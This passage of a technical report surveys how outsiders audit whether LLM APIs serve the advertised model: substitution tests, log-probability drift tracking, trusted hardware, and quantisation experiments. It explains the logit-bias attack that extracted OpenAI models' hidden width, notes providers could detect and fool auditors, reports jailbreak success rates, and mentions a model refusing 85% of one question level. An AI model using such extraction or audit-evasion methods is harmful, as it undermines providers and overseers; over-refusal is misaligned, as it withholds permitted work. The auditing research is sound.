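Here s(t) is the surprisal of token t, the negative logarithm of its probability. H(t) and σ²(t) are the mean and variance of the surprisal of tokens the model would generate at that point. A large z means that the reply is much more surprising than the model's own text. The auditor chooses the temperature that brings the sum of the z scores closest to zero, which cancels most shifts that affect every reply. They then count the replies with z above 3 and compare the count with a limit that honest configurations rarely exceed.

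With 200 requests, API-TAIL wrongly flagged each of 26 ordinary endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. When another model supplied 10% of the replies, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took a few minutes of processor time. The method did badly on one closely related substitute, the previous release of the same Qwen model. When that model ran on its developer's own platform and wrote long replies, API-TAIL detected it at most 7% of the time, even when it supplied 25% of the replies.

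It is also a poor test for quantisation, partly by design. It flagged eight endpoints with FP4 weights in at most 1.3% of audits with short replies. With longer replies, it flagged the Gemma endpoints among them in 2% to 53% of audits, but most of those Gemma endpoints also ignored the requested temperature, so FP4 may not be the reason. When Mei and colleagues adjusted two other tests, the rank test and the MMD, to accept the same honest configurations, neither detected a 10% substitution at all. An auditor must therefore choose between detecting any difference, including harmless ones, and detecting only substitutions.

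### Log probabilities and serving noise

Log probabilities show small changes that are hard to detect from text alone. In the example from the first section, rounding lowered the probability of the leading token from 51.2% to 49.5%. An API that returns log probabilities would show this as a shift from −0.67 to −0.70. A tester who sees only which token the server chose would need about 13,000 replies from before the change and 13,000 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift.

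The log probabilities an API returns fluctuate even when nobody has changed the model. A processor rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. The order depends on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is processing. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 repeatedly for two weeks and found that the log probabilities fluctuated around a stable average.

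In April 2025, Cai and colleagues concluded that log probabilities offer "stronger guarantees when available". In the version for the NeurIPS conference later that year, they called all software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable" and wrote that serving noise defeats tests based on log probabilities. The later verdict seems right for an auditor who compares single values from an unknown server with values from their own machine, but it is too harsh for repeated measurements at one endpoint, where averaging removes much of the noise.

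A bigger obstacle for closed models is that log probabilities are often unavailable. In March 2025, OpenAI's API returned up to 20 per token and Anthropic's returned none. Chauvin and colleagues found that 164 of the 710 OpenRouter endpoints they could reach (23%), including all of xAI's, returned log probabilities. GPT-6 Astra doesn't return them, so testers can't use them to test one of the most important current models.

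### Tests that need the provider's help

Much of the difficulty in comparing texts comes from random sampling. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, remove most of it by having the provider and the auditor use the same seed. Common serving software samples by adding a random number g(i) to each token's score z(i) and choosing the token with the highest total:

token = the i with the largest z(i) + T · g(i)

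An auditor with the seed can generate the same random numbers, add them to the scores from the reference weights and work out which token the host should have returned. Suppose two tokens have scores of 2.00 and 1.95 and random numbers of 0.30 and 0.32, at a temperature of 1. The totals are 2.30 and 2.27, so the host should return the first token. If it returns the second, the gap is 0.03, which rounding noise could explain, but a gap of 1.5 would be suspicious. The auditor averages these gaps over many tokens.

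For an honest host, more than 98% of tokens matched. DiFR distinguished 4-bit copies from the originals almost perfectly within 300 tokens. An 8-bit key-value cache took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect. Auditors of open-weight hosts can also use the method without a seed by setting the temperature to 0, so that no random numbers are involved.

Legitimate differences in hardware and software still create some uncertainty. For one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an unaltered copy running on different serving software produced gaps about as large as those from an 8-bit cache. Karvonen and colleagues left that software out of their main comparison and note that users must decide which differences to accept. Even without that software, variation between processors hid a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

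A second version of DiFR needs only two tokens to detect a 4-bit copy, but the provider has to send a compressed record of the model's intermediate values with its reply. The auditor runs the same text through the reference weights and compares the records. A match doesn't prove that the model wrote the text, because a provider could write it with a model that needs less computation and then run the genuine one over it, though that would defeat the purpose of the substitution.

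Both versions require the weights, so outsiders can't use them on closed models. A developer could run them internally or let an auditor run them on its premises. Keri Warr, who worked on DiFR, works at Anthropic. The team also simulated faults in which the server occasionally chose the wrong token.

In theory, a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof could verify a closed model by showing that the server carried out a particular calculation, without exposing the model's weights. Current methods are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 800 seconds to prove a single step of a 13-billion-parameter model, which comes to 18 days for a reply of 2,000 tokens.

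Trusted hardware is more practical. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that the machine's operator can't secretly alter while it runs. The processor computes a hash of the files it loads, which is a short code that changes if any bit of the files changes. It signs the hash with a key from the chipmaker, and customers can check the signature. Cai and colleagues found "only a modest performance overhead", although they measured it with Llama 3 8B on a single H100. The overhead could be higher for a model that needs many processors.

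If the developer published the hash of the weights it had benchmarked, such an attestation would let customers check that the server had loaded exactly the same file, without revealing the weights. But the developer could still change the hidden prompt or the reasoning effort, or route some requests to a machine without an attestation. It could also store the key-value cache at lower precision, unless the signed record covered the serving software and its settings. Customers would also have to trust the chipmaker.

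### Closed models can only be compared with themselves

The rank test, API-TAIL and DiFR need a local copy of the advertised model. The MMD test and IRIS can use a sample of trusted replies instead, but for a closed model those replies have to come from the developer's own service. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests relays for Claude, GPT and other models by comparing them with reference endpoints. Like the reseller audits described earlier, it can't show whether the reference itself is quantised.

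Outsiders can still test whether a closed model changes over time. Chauvin and colleagues developed a cheap way to do this with log probabilities. The tester repeatedly sends the letter "x", requests a single token, and averages the log probability of each candidate token over a period. They then compare two periods:

S = average over tokens of |mean in period 1 − mean in period 2|

As with the MMD, a permutation test shows whether chance could explain S. In laboratory trials on five small models, the method could detect a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking an endpoint every hour would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the MMD and $332 for a set of 100 multiple-choice questions. The trials included added noise and deleted weights but no quantised copies. Quantisation also changes most of a model's weights, so the method should be able to detect it,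 but the trials don't show how reliably.

The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. The other three were in closed models, including GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure cloud and xAI's Grok 4. They detected no changes at the 19 endpoints on OpenAI's own API, where they would have expected about six at the average rate for all providers. Two hosts, Lambda and Nebius, refused to give details of suspected changes, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

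This is some of the best evidence that a closed developer kept its models stable, but it doesn't rule out careful quantisation. To avoid false alarms in live monitoring, the researchers reported a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was far above its usual level. An S of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The rounding example above shifted a log probability by only 0.03. A developer could therefore have converted a model to 8 bits during those months without triggering an alert. The method also uses only the first token, so it would miss a change that only made replies end sooner.

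*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for APIs that don't provide log probabilities. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which the two most likely next tokens have nearly equal scores. At a low temperature, a tiny change in those scores can reverse which token the server usually chooses. With scores of 2.00 and 1.95 and a temperature of 0.01, the server chooses the first token 99% of the time. If rounding changes the scores to 1.97 and 1.99, it chooses that token only 12% of the time, and a handful of replies is enough to reveal the change. The researchers found suitable prompts for most of the endpoints they tested. The method performed about as well as the best ones based on log probabilities and cost one thirtieth as much as existing alternatives.

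Border inputs are less useful for the newest closed models. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature, and a model that thinks before answering may reason differently each time. Testers therefore have to compare ordinary replies, which takes many more requests. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes a way to audit reasoning effort without a reference model, but reasoning effort can change while the weights and their precision stay the same.

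A provider that wanted to deceive testers could also try to recognise their requests and answer them with the genuine model.

None of these comparisons can detect quantisation that has been in place since launch. Suppose a developer benchmarks a model at 16 bits but serves it at 8 bits on every official channel from launch. Later replies from the developer's API will match those from launch, and replies from Azure and honest resellers will match them too. Unless the loss in quality is large enough to show up in benchmark scores, outsiders would need something from the system the developer originally tested, such as a signed hash of its weights or a large sample of its replies.

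## Indirect evidence on the size and precision of closed models

Comparing replies can't show how a closed model has run since launch, so outsiders have looked for clues to its size and precision in the mathematical structure of its outputs, its speed, its price and its knowledge of obscure facts. In 2024 this work produced exact figures for one dimension of several OpenAI models. The methods that still work on current models give only rough estimates of size and don't reveal precision.

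### Recovering a model's width from its outputs

A model's last layer converts an internal list of h numbers into a score for every token. The number h is the model's hidden width. If g(1) to g(h) are the internal numbers and w(1) to w(h) are the columns of the last layer's weights, the full list of scores is

z = g(1) · w(1) + g(2) · w(2) + … + g(h) · w(h)

Every output is therefore a weighted sum of the same h columns, so even if a model returns 100,000 scores, they can vary in only h independent directions.

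In a model with three tokens, a width of two, and the columns (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), the third score always equals the sum of the first two. Once a tester has seen the outputs (2, 1, 3) and (1, 4, 5), every later output is a linear combination of them, such as their sum, (3, 5, 8). The tester can find the width, h, by collecting outputs until new ones stop adding independent directions.

Rounding noise makes it hard to count the independent directions in a model's outputs, so Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, computed singular values, which measure how much the outputs vary in each direction. For an open-weight model with a width of 2,048, these values fell sharply after the 2,047th.

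Commercial APIs returned log probabilities for only the top few tokens, but they also let customers add a bias B to the score of any token they chose. Carlini and colleagues used this to push four tokens at a time into the top five, next to the usual favourite R. If y is the log probability that the API returns, then

z(i) − z(R) = y(i) − y(R) − B

Repeating this for every token reconstructs the whole list of scores, apart from a constant.

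The attack found widths of 1,024 for OpenAI's ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, at a cost of one or two dollars each. It also found the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo. OpenAI confirmed all five widths but asked the researchers not to publish those of the gpt-3.5-turbo models.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, published an estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's width. Their singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th, but they took the true width to be 4,096 because widths are traditionally powers of two and faulty outputs would raise the measured width. That is a reasonable guess, but babbage-002's confirmed width of 1,536 isn't a power of two. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) adds that the measured width can overstate the number of dimensions that carry content in some architectures.

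### From width to number of parameters

In a conventional model, each layer has about 4h² weights for attention, which relates tokens to one another, and 8h² for the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. With L layers, the total is roughly

N ≈ 12 · L · h²

A model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 has 6.4 billion parameters. Finlayson and colleagues concluded that gpt-3.5-turbo probably used about 7 billion parameters per token, since most known models of that width have about that many. However, the outputs don't reveal the number of layers, and a width of 4,600 instead of 4,096 would raise the total by a quarter.

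The formula fails for a mixture of experts, because each expert is a separate feed-forward part. If the 32-layer model had 16 full-sized experts per layer and used one for each token, its width would be the same and it would still use 6.4 billion parameters per token, but it would have about 71 billion in total. Experts also vary in size, so width doesn't determine the number of active parameters either.

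Width doesn't indicate precision either, because rounding the weights doesn't change the number of columns. Carlini and colleagues suggested a possible way to find the number format. Their attack recovers the last layer only up to an unknown transformation, so infinitely many sets of weights fit the outputs. If the real weights are quantised, only one of these sets should consist entirely of values that the format allows. Finding that set is computationally very hard in general, and they left it to future work. Even if this worked, it would identify the format of only the last layer, which developers often keep at higher precision than the rest.

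Carlini and colleagues warned the companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Among other defences, the researchers had proposed forbidding biases and log probabilities in the same request, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive.

These restrictions also deprive evaluators of a useful test. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out that if a model's outputs change but still lie in the same h-dimensional space, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the space changes, the last layer has new weights. Evaluators can't use the original version of this test on GPT-6 Astra because its API returns no log probabilities.

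### What speed can and can't show

Because a server rereads a model's active weights each time it runs the model, its memory bandwidth limits how large a fast model can be:

N · p ≤ n · B / v

Memory bandwidth limits a model's size to N ≤ nB/(pv), where N is the number of active parameters, n the number of processors, B the memory bandwidth of each, p the bytes per parameter, and v the tokens per second for one user. Eight H100s that each read 3.35 TB per second can read 26.8 TB per second together. At 100 tokens per second, they can read at most 268 GB per token, enough for 134 billion active parameters at 16 bits, 268 billion at 8 bits or 536 billion at 4 bits.

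Size and precision appear in the formula only as a product, so speed alone can't separate them. A model with 200 billion active parameters at 8 bits and one with 100 billion at 16 bits need the same memory traffic.

Real servers don't reach this limit. In *Inference economics of language models*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) assumes that H100s sustain 75% of their advertised bandwidth. The processors also have to exchange results several times per layer. By Erdil's figures, an 80-layer model on eight H100s would spend about 4 of its 10 milliseconds per token on these exchanges and on starting calculations. In the remaining time the processors could read about 117 GB, enough for 59 billion parameters at 16 bits or 117 billion at 8.

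Other factors push the limit up. An outsider doesn't know how many processors the provider uses, and newer chips read memory faster. Many providers probably also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. A correction rule ensures that the results follow exactly the same probabilities as the large model's own output, so this saves time without reducing the model. If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability a, and the draft has d tokens, one pass yields on average

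(1 − a^d) / (1 − a)

tokens. With a = 0.8 and d = 5, that is about 3.4. The large model then needs only about 30 passes per second to deliver 100 tokens. Each pass could read up to 900 GB, which raises the 16-bit limit from 134 to about 450 billion parameters, ignoring the time the small model needs.

In Erdil's calculations, speculative decoding raises the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens per second at a similar cost. Erdil also found that the fastest host of Llama 3 70B was too fast for the price it charged, even assuming 8-bit weights, unless it used speculative decoding or a similar technique. An outsider who overlooked that possibility might have wrongly concluded that the host was using 4-bit weights.

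Changes in speed are weak evidence too. In Erdil's approximation, the shortest possible time per token for a large model on the best number of processors is proportional to the cube root of the number of parameters times the bits used to store each one. Halving the precision would therefore increase the top speed by only 26%, and lighter traffic could produce the same difference.

### Estimates from speed and price

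Price also gives some information about a model's size, because a provider can't charge less than its costs for long. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) estimates size from both price and speed. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second for $10 per million output tokens, while GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than about 55 and cost $30. Using a model of serving costs, Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had roughly 200 billion parameters, about an eighth as many as the original GPT-4. The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was slower and cost $15, was about 400 billion.

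Erdil warned that the GPT-4o figure could easily be off by a factor of two. It also depends on GPT-4 having 1.8 trillion parameters, which OpenAI has never confirmed. If OpenAI had halved the precision between the two models, GPT-4o could be almost twice as large at the same speed and price. The conclusion that models had shrunk is more secure than either number. Erdil expected the next generation to match or exceed GPT-4's size, so these estimates aren't a guide to current models.

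Prices have fallen too fast for quantisation to be the main cause. Quantising weights from 16 to 4 bits makes them four times smaller, and a developer can do it only once. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Earlier estimates collected in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance.

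Smaller and better-trained models explain much more of the decline in prices than lower precision does. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were at most about a year behind the frontier. A price cut for an existing model, such as o3, is very weak evidence of lower precision, because it can have many other causes.

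### Estimates from obscure facts

A model can work out the answer to an arithmetic problem, but it must have stored the founding year of a little-known museum. More parameters leave more room for such facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, put about 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity to 201 models and fitted a line to the results of 93 open-weight ones:

A = 0.159 · log₁₀(N) + constant

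A is the share of correct answers, averaged over seven levels of difficulty, and N is the total number of parameters. A tenfold increase in N adds about 16 percentage points to A. Li uses this line to estimate a closed model's size from its score. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which corresponds to about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The estimate for Claude Fable 5 is 3.5 trillion, with an interval from 1.1 to 11.2 trillion.

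Li found that in mixture-of-experts models, recall tracks total parameters better than active parameters. Estimates based on recall therefore complement those based on speed, which depends more on active parameters. But small differences in score change the estimated size a lot. When Li switched on thinking for DeepSeek V4 Pro, its score rose by 17.3 points with the same weights. On Li's line, a gap that large corresponds to a twelvefold difference in size.

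Refusals also distort estimates of model size. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points lower than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it refused 85% of the questions at one difficult level, compared with 15% for the older model. The estimate for Claude Opus falls from about 1.3 trillion parameters in version 4.6 to 236 billion in version 4.8. Li attributes this to more frequent refusals and treats such figures as lower bounds, so they aren't evidence that Anthropic has been serving a smaller Opus.

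*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) finds that recall depends on both model size and how often a topic appears in the training data, so a model trained on more text about museums could look larger than it is. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that models often store rare facts but fail to retrieve them, which weakens the assumption that a wrong answer means the model lacked the capacity to store the fact.

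The history of the GPT-5.5 estimate is another reason for caution. The first version of Li's paper put the model at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that the code raised negative scores to zero, although the paper said otherwise. This inflated the scores of small models that guessed a lot. They also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, which they didn't trust either.

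Li replied that an AI agent had helped produce the paper in about four days, and that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". The revised version no longer penalises wrong answers and gives an estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters. A good fit to open-weight models doesn't show which scoring rule is right. Sturb and LawrenceC tried a milder penalty that fitted those models even better than Li's original rule, but they considered its estimates for closed models implausibly low.

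Li's data can also help test whether two closed models share weights, because independently trained models rarely invent the same wrong answer to an obscure question. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer in 56% of the cases where both were wrong, compared with less than 10% for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. This suggests that GPT-5.1 is more than a lightly adjusted GPT-5. However, some of Li's comparisons rest on fewer than ten shared errors. The test would also probably miss quantisation, since a quantised copy would likely repeat most of the original's mistakes.

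The errors are far too large for an outsider to work out a model's precision by dividing the memory traffic implied by its speed by the parameter count implied by its knowledge. If the parameter count is uncertain by a factor of 3.2 and memory traffic by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the result is uncertain by a factor of nearly four in either direction, about the same as the difference between 16 and 4 bits. For a mixture of experts, the outsider would also have to guess how many of the parameters are active.

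### What developers have published about low precision

Developers' publications are better evidence on precision than any of these estimates. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and OpenAI have all trained models to run with 4-bit expert weights. OpenAI's documentation for gpt-oss, released in August 2025, says that the later stages of training used MXFP4 for the expert weights and that OpenAI ran all its evaluations in the same format. At least one leading developer of closed models therefore knows how to build a good 4-bit model and has judged one fit for release.

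Carlini and colleagues state that large production models typically store each weight in 4 or 8 bits. Some of the team worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI and could have known this, but they mention it only in passing while discussing future work, and they cite no source and name no model. Erdil calls quantisation one of the main techniques API providers use to cut costs, but the study's data on providers' speeds and prices are for open-weight Llama models. Erdil assumed 16-bit precision for GPT-4.

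This evidence, together with the savings in memory and time, makes it likely that developers of leading closed models routinely serve much of each model at 8 bits or fewer. It doesn't prove that any particular model is served this way, and OpenAI's "not quantized" remark about o3 suggests that the practice wasn't universal in 2025.

Even if low precision is routine, developers may have tested the low-precision version, as with gpt-oss and Kimi K2 Thinking. A mismatch between the tested and served versions is more plausible for older models that were trained and tested at 16 bits and are still served years later. New chips give developers a reason to convert such models to lower precision, but none of the recorded cases shows a developer doing so.

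The table grades the inferences by how far the evidence supports them.

| Inference | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden width of five OpenAI models available in January 2024 | Structure of the outputs, confirmed by OpenAI | Very strong |
| Number of parameters from width | Typical proportions of known models | Moderate for conventional models, weak for mixtures of experts |
| Upper limit on active parameters times bytes per parameter | Speed | Moderate if the hardware and decoding method are known, otherwise weak |
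| GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters | Speed, price and an unconfirmed size for GPT-4 | Weak |
| GPT-5.5 has several trillion parameters | Factual recall | Weak |
| A developer quantised a model when it cut the price | Price | Very weak |
| Developers often serve closed models at 8 bits or fewer | Published practice, an aside by industry researchers, savings | Moderate |
| A closed model runs at lower precision than in its published tests | No direct evidence | Unsupported for any named model |

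## Controlled experiments on how quantisation and serving software change scores

Outsiders can measure the effect of quantisation on an open-weight model by rounding its weights and repeating the same tests, which they can't do with a closed model. In such experiments, a careful conversion to 8 bits usually changes scores by less than a point. Conversion to 4 bits lowers them slightly more, mainly in small models and on hard problems, and conversion to 3 bits can lower them severely. Changing only the serving software, with the weights left at 16 bits, moved one score by 16.6 points.

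### Eight bits

Cai and colleagues compared five models with FP8 copies on four benchmarks. Of the 20 scores, 13 fell and seven rose. The largest fall was on MATH, a set of competition problems, where Llama 3 8B dropped from 20.4% to 15.2%. The 70B model scored 35.6% on MATH in both versions, but its score on GPQA Diamond rose from 29.6% to 33.2%. Rounding can't have added to the model's scientific knowledge. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so the gain amounts to about seven more correct answers.

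The fall on MATH is less certain because the FP8 copy of Llama 3 8B showed no variation across four runs, even though the researchers used a temperature of 0.5, at which answers normally vary. The paper doesn't explain this. If the four runs weren't independent, they provide no more evidence than a single run. The researchers measured scores more precisely on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, and no model's score changed by more than half a point.

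The largest early study, *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (Kurtić, Marques and colleagues, 2024), found even smaller effects in more than 500,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 in three sizes. The table shows how many points each quantised copy gained or lost against the 16-bit original. The harder tests are scored so that guessing earns zero, and RULER tests how well a model uses texts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens.

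| Model | Format | Standard tests, average | Harder tests, average | HumanEval (programming) | RULER (long texts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | FP8 | −0.5 | +0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 8B | INT8 | +0.2 | +0.4 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| 8B | INT4 weights | −1.0 | −1.1 | −0.2 | −1.7 |
| 70B | FP8 | −0.2 | 0.0 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| 70B | INT8 | −0.1 | −1.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| 70B | INT4 weights | −0.4 | −1.1 | +0.8 | −1.1 |
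| 405B | FP8 | +0.1 | 0.0 | +0.2 | not run |
| 405B | INT8 | −0.6 | −0.8 | +0.1 | not run |
| 405B | INT4 weights | 0.0 | −0.5 | −1.7 | not run |

Most of Kurtić's team worked at Red Hat AI, which publishes quantised models and benefits if customers trust them. The team also tuned its conversions carefully, which made a large difference. Lee and colleagues had earlier reported that an INT8 copy of the 405B model lost ten points on the harder tests. Kurtić's team reduced the loss to 0.7 points with the same number of bits.

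Other studies also find that 8-bit losses are usually small, with occasional exceptions. *Towards Green AI* (2026) reports that several 8-bit methods mostly kept accuracy within 2.5% of the original. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) finds typical losses of 1 to 4% in small, older models, but an 8-bit copy of Phi-2 lost 17% on a test of judging film reviews. Someone who knows only that an endpoint runs at 8 bits should therefore expect a negligible loss but cannot rule out a large one on a particular task.

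### Four bits, three bits and the quality of the conversion

Below 8 bits, the conversion method starts to matter as much as the number of bits. The simplest method rounds every weight to the nearest available value. Better ones, such as GPTQ and AWQ, run sample text through the model and use the results to protect the weights that affect its output most.

*Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) compared several quantisation methods on reasoning models. The scores below are averages over six benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and general reasoning.

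| Model | Version | Average score | Change in length of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 16-bit original | 72.5% | – |
| Qwen3 4B | 4-bit, simple rounding | 61.2% | +42.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4-bit, four better methods | 70.7% to 73.2% | +4.7% to +12.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 3-bit, four better methods | 45.7% to 67.1% | +24.5% to +292.1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 16-bit original | 74.8% | – |
| Qwen3 30B | 4-bit, simple rounding | 75.6% | +43.0% |
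| Qwen3 30B | 4-bit, three better methods | 74.1% to 77.3% | +3.7% to +14.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 3-bit, three better methods | 64.4% to 74.7% | +19.0% to +60.1% |

These averages have a standard error of nearly two points, because the team used only 100 questions from most benchmarks and 30 from AIME, a mathematics competition. The 4-bit copy probably scored as high as 77.3% by luck. But the scores of some 3-bit copies fell by far more than chance could explain. One copy of the 4B model solved 20% of the AIME problems, compared with 76.7% for the original.

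The choice of sample text can determine whether a conversion works. For a 3-bit copy of Qwen3 4B, using worked mathematics instead of Wikipedia articles as the sample text raised accuracy from 28% to 65%. Training the model to stay accurate after rounding brought accuracy to 68%, compared with 73% for the original model. The training result supports the approach Moonshot and DeepSeek take with their 4-bit models, although they train at a much larger scale and for 4 bits rather than 3.

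*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reached similar conclusions about reasoning models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. With the best methods, 8-bit weights and activations preserved accuracy, 4-bit weights lowered it by about a point, and 3-bit weights were risky. Quantising only the key-value cache to 4 bits also lowered accuracy by at most about a point. A developer that had promised not to change a model's weights could still quantise the cache.

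*Quantize with Confidence?* (2026) finds that 4-bit copies of models were mostly as accurate as the originals at programming. The exceptions were mainly on the most complex Python benchmark, where one quantisation method made the code significantly worse and another made it significantly better for one of the models. All the 4-bit figures in this part come from models converted after training, none of them to MXFP4 or NVFP4, so they are only a rough guide to models that developers release in those formats.

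### Hard problems, longer thinking and agents

Quantisation lowers scores more on harder problems. Liu and colleagues found that the drop was up to four times as large on AIME problems as on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. A hard problem may need thousands of tokens of reasoning, and an early mistake can make all the later steps wrong. Easy benchmarks can therefore make quantisation look less harmful than it is.

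The two teams seem to disagree about whether quantisation lengthens a model's reasoning. Liu and colleagues saw no increase unless accuracy also fell noticeably, whereas Lian and colleagues saw one in most of their 4-bit copies. The disagreement is small for good conversions, since three of the seven lengthened the reasoning by less than 5%. The teams also used different settings, with Lian and colleagues always taking the most likely token, which can make some reasoning models repeat themselves, and Liu and colleagues sampling at a temperature of 0.6. Both teams agree that aggressive quantisation lengthens the reasoning, especially in small models.

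Quantising Qwen3 30B by simple rounding left its average score intact but made its reasoning 43% longer. A tight limit on output tokens could then lower the score by cutting off answers that would have been correct. The longer reasoning would also cost API customers more.

Rounding might lower scores more on agent tasks, because agents have to get many steps right in a row. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and any error ruins it. If rounding raises the chance of an error from 0.1% to 0.2% per step, the success rate falls from 90% to 82%, although the difference would hardly show in a test of single steps.

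The available measurements show small losses in tool use at 4 bits. Lian and colleagues tested models on tasks that took several turns and about seven tool calls each. Qwen3 4B scored 52.1% originally and 50.9% at 4 bits, while Qwen3 30B scored 55.9% and 54.1%. At 3 bits, the 4B model fell to 31.4% and the 30B model to 47.3%. Current agents often do far longer tasks, and these results don't rule out larger losses on those.

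Long inputs alone do not seem to make quantised models score much worse. On RULER, none of the 8-bit copies of Llama 3.1 lost more than 0.8 points, and the two 4-bit copies lost 1.1 and 1.7. These figures are averages over several text lengths, so the loss at the longest could be larger.

### Equal scores with different answers

A score doesn't show which questions a model got right. Let a be the share of questions that go from right to wrong after quantisation, and b the share that go from wrong to right. Then

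change in score = b − a

share of results that flip = a + b

If quantisation corrects about as many answers as it spoils, the score stays almost the same however many answers flip. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) tested six quantisation schemes on seven tasks and found that accuracy changed by at most 2%, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only one scheme, which stored the weights in 8 bits and left the activations at 16, caused almost no flips.

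*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) found the same pattern in public records of 1,707 cases in which a model and a quantised copy were run on the same task. The typical share of flipped results was about five times the typical change in score. In 145 cases the two scores were identical, but in 128 of these the copy had got different questions right. In the most extreme of these, on an MMLU subject with 198 questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right.

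Newer conversions flip fewer answers. Volunteers' quantised copies of 2023 models flipped a median of 13.7% of answers and changed scores by a median of 2.6 points. Red Hat's FP8, INT8 and INT4 copies of Llama 3.1 flipped a median of 4.8% of answers and changed scores by a median of 0.9 points. The Llama 3.1 results come only from Red Hat's own conversions and tests, so other hosts' copies may be worse.

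*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) helps to explain why gains and losses nearly cancel. Felicio gave 19 open models and 802 altered copies the same preceding text and checked whether their most likely next tokens agreed. Where the top two tokens had nearly equal scores, quantisation narrowed the gap about as often as it widened it, so in this respect rounding acts much like random noise. If the questions that flip are mostly ones where the model scored two answers almost equally, such noise will correct some answers and make others wrong.

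Felicio also found a simple way to predict how many tokens change. Let p(i) be the probability that the original gives to token i, and q(i) the probability that the copy gives to it. The total variation between them is

TV = ½ Σ |p(i) − q(i)|

In the earlier example, rounding changed two probabilities from 51.2% and 48.8% to 49.5% and 50.5%, so TV is 1.7%. Averaged over a text, TV almost equals the share of positions where the most likely token changes (the median ratio was 1.05). If the average TV is 2%, the most likely token changes at about 2% of positions.

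Even a low rate of token changes will alter most long replies. If each token has an independent 1% chance of changing, a ten-token reply stays the same about 90% of the time, but a 500-token reply does so less than 1% of the time. Scores are much more stable than wording because the new text may still reach the same answer.

Copies of a model that share the label "4-bit GPTQ" can still differ. Singh made 4-bit copies with GPTQ and AWQ, using five samples of text from the same source. In five of eight comparisons, which method scored higher depended on the sample. For Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K, the two methods were 0.58 points apart on average, but 17.7% of results differed between them.

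Claims that a conversion is "lossless" usually rest on the change in score alone. Singh examined 16 such claims in papers, model descriptions and vendors' documentation. None came with a tolerance set in advance or with question-by-question results for the tasks it relied on, so readers can't check the claims, though they may well be true.

### Safety tests

Studies of capability can't show whether quantisation changes refusals or other safety behaviour, and there is little direct evidence. *Attestable Audits* (2025) reports that 2-bit, 4-bit and 8-bit copies of a model produced toxic text in 10, 12 and 11 of 500 replies. These differences are no larger than chance would produce, but with so few toxic replies, the test could easily miss a 50% increase. It also didn't include the 16-bit original for comparison, and it measured toxic language, not whether the model helps with dangerous requests.

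A stronger warning comes from an experiment without quantisation. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same 16-bit weights on different serving programs and tried to make the models comply with harmful requests. For DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, the success rate of these attacks varied by 8.9 percentage points between programs, with a low of 51.8%. Llama 3.1 8B consistently resisted the attacks.

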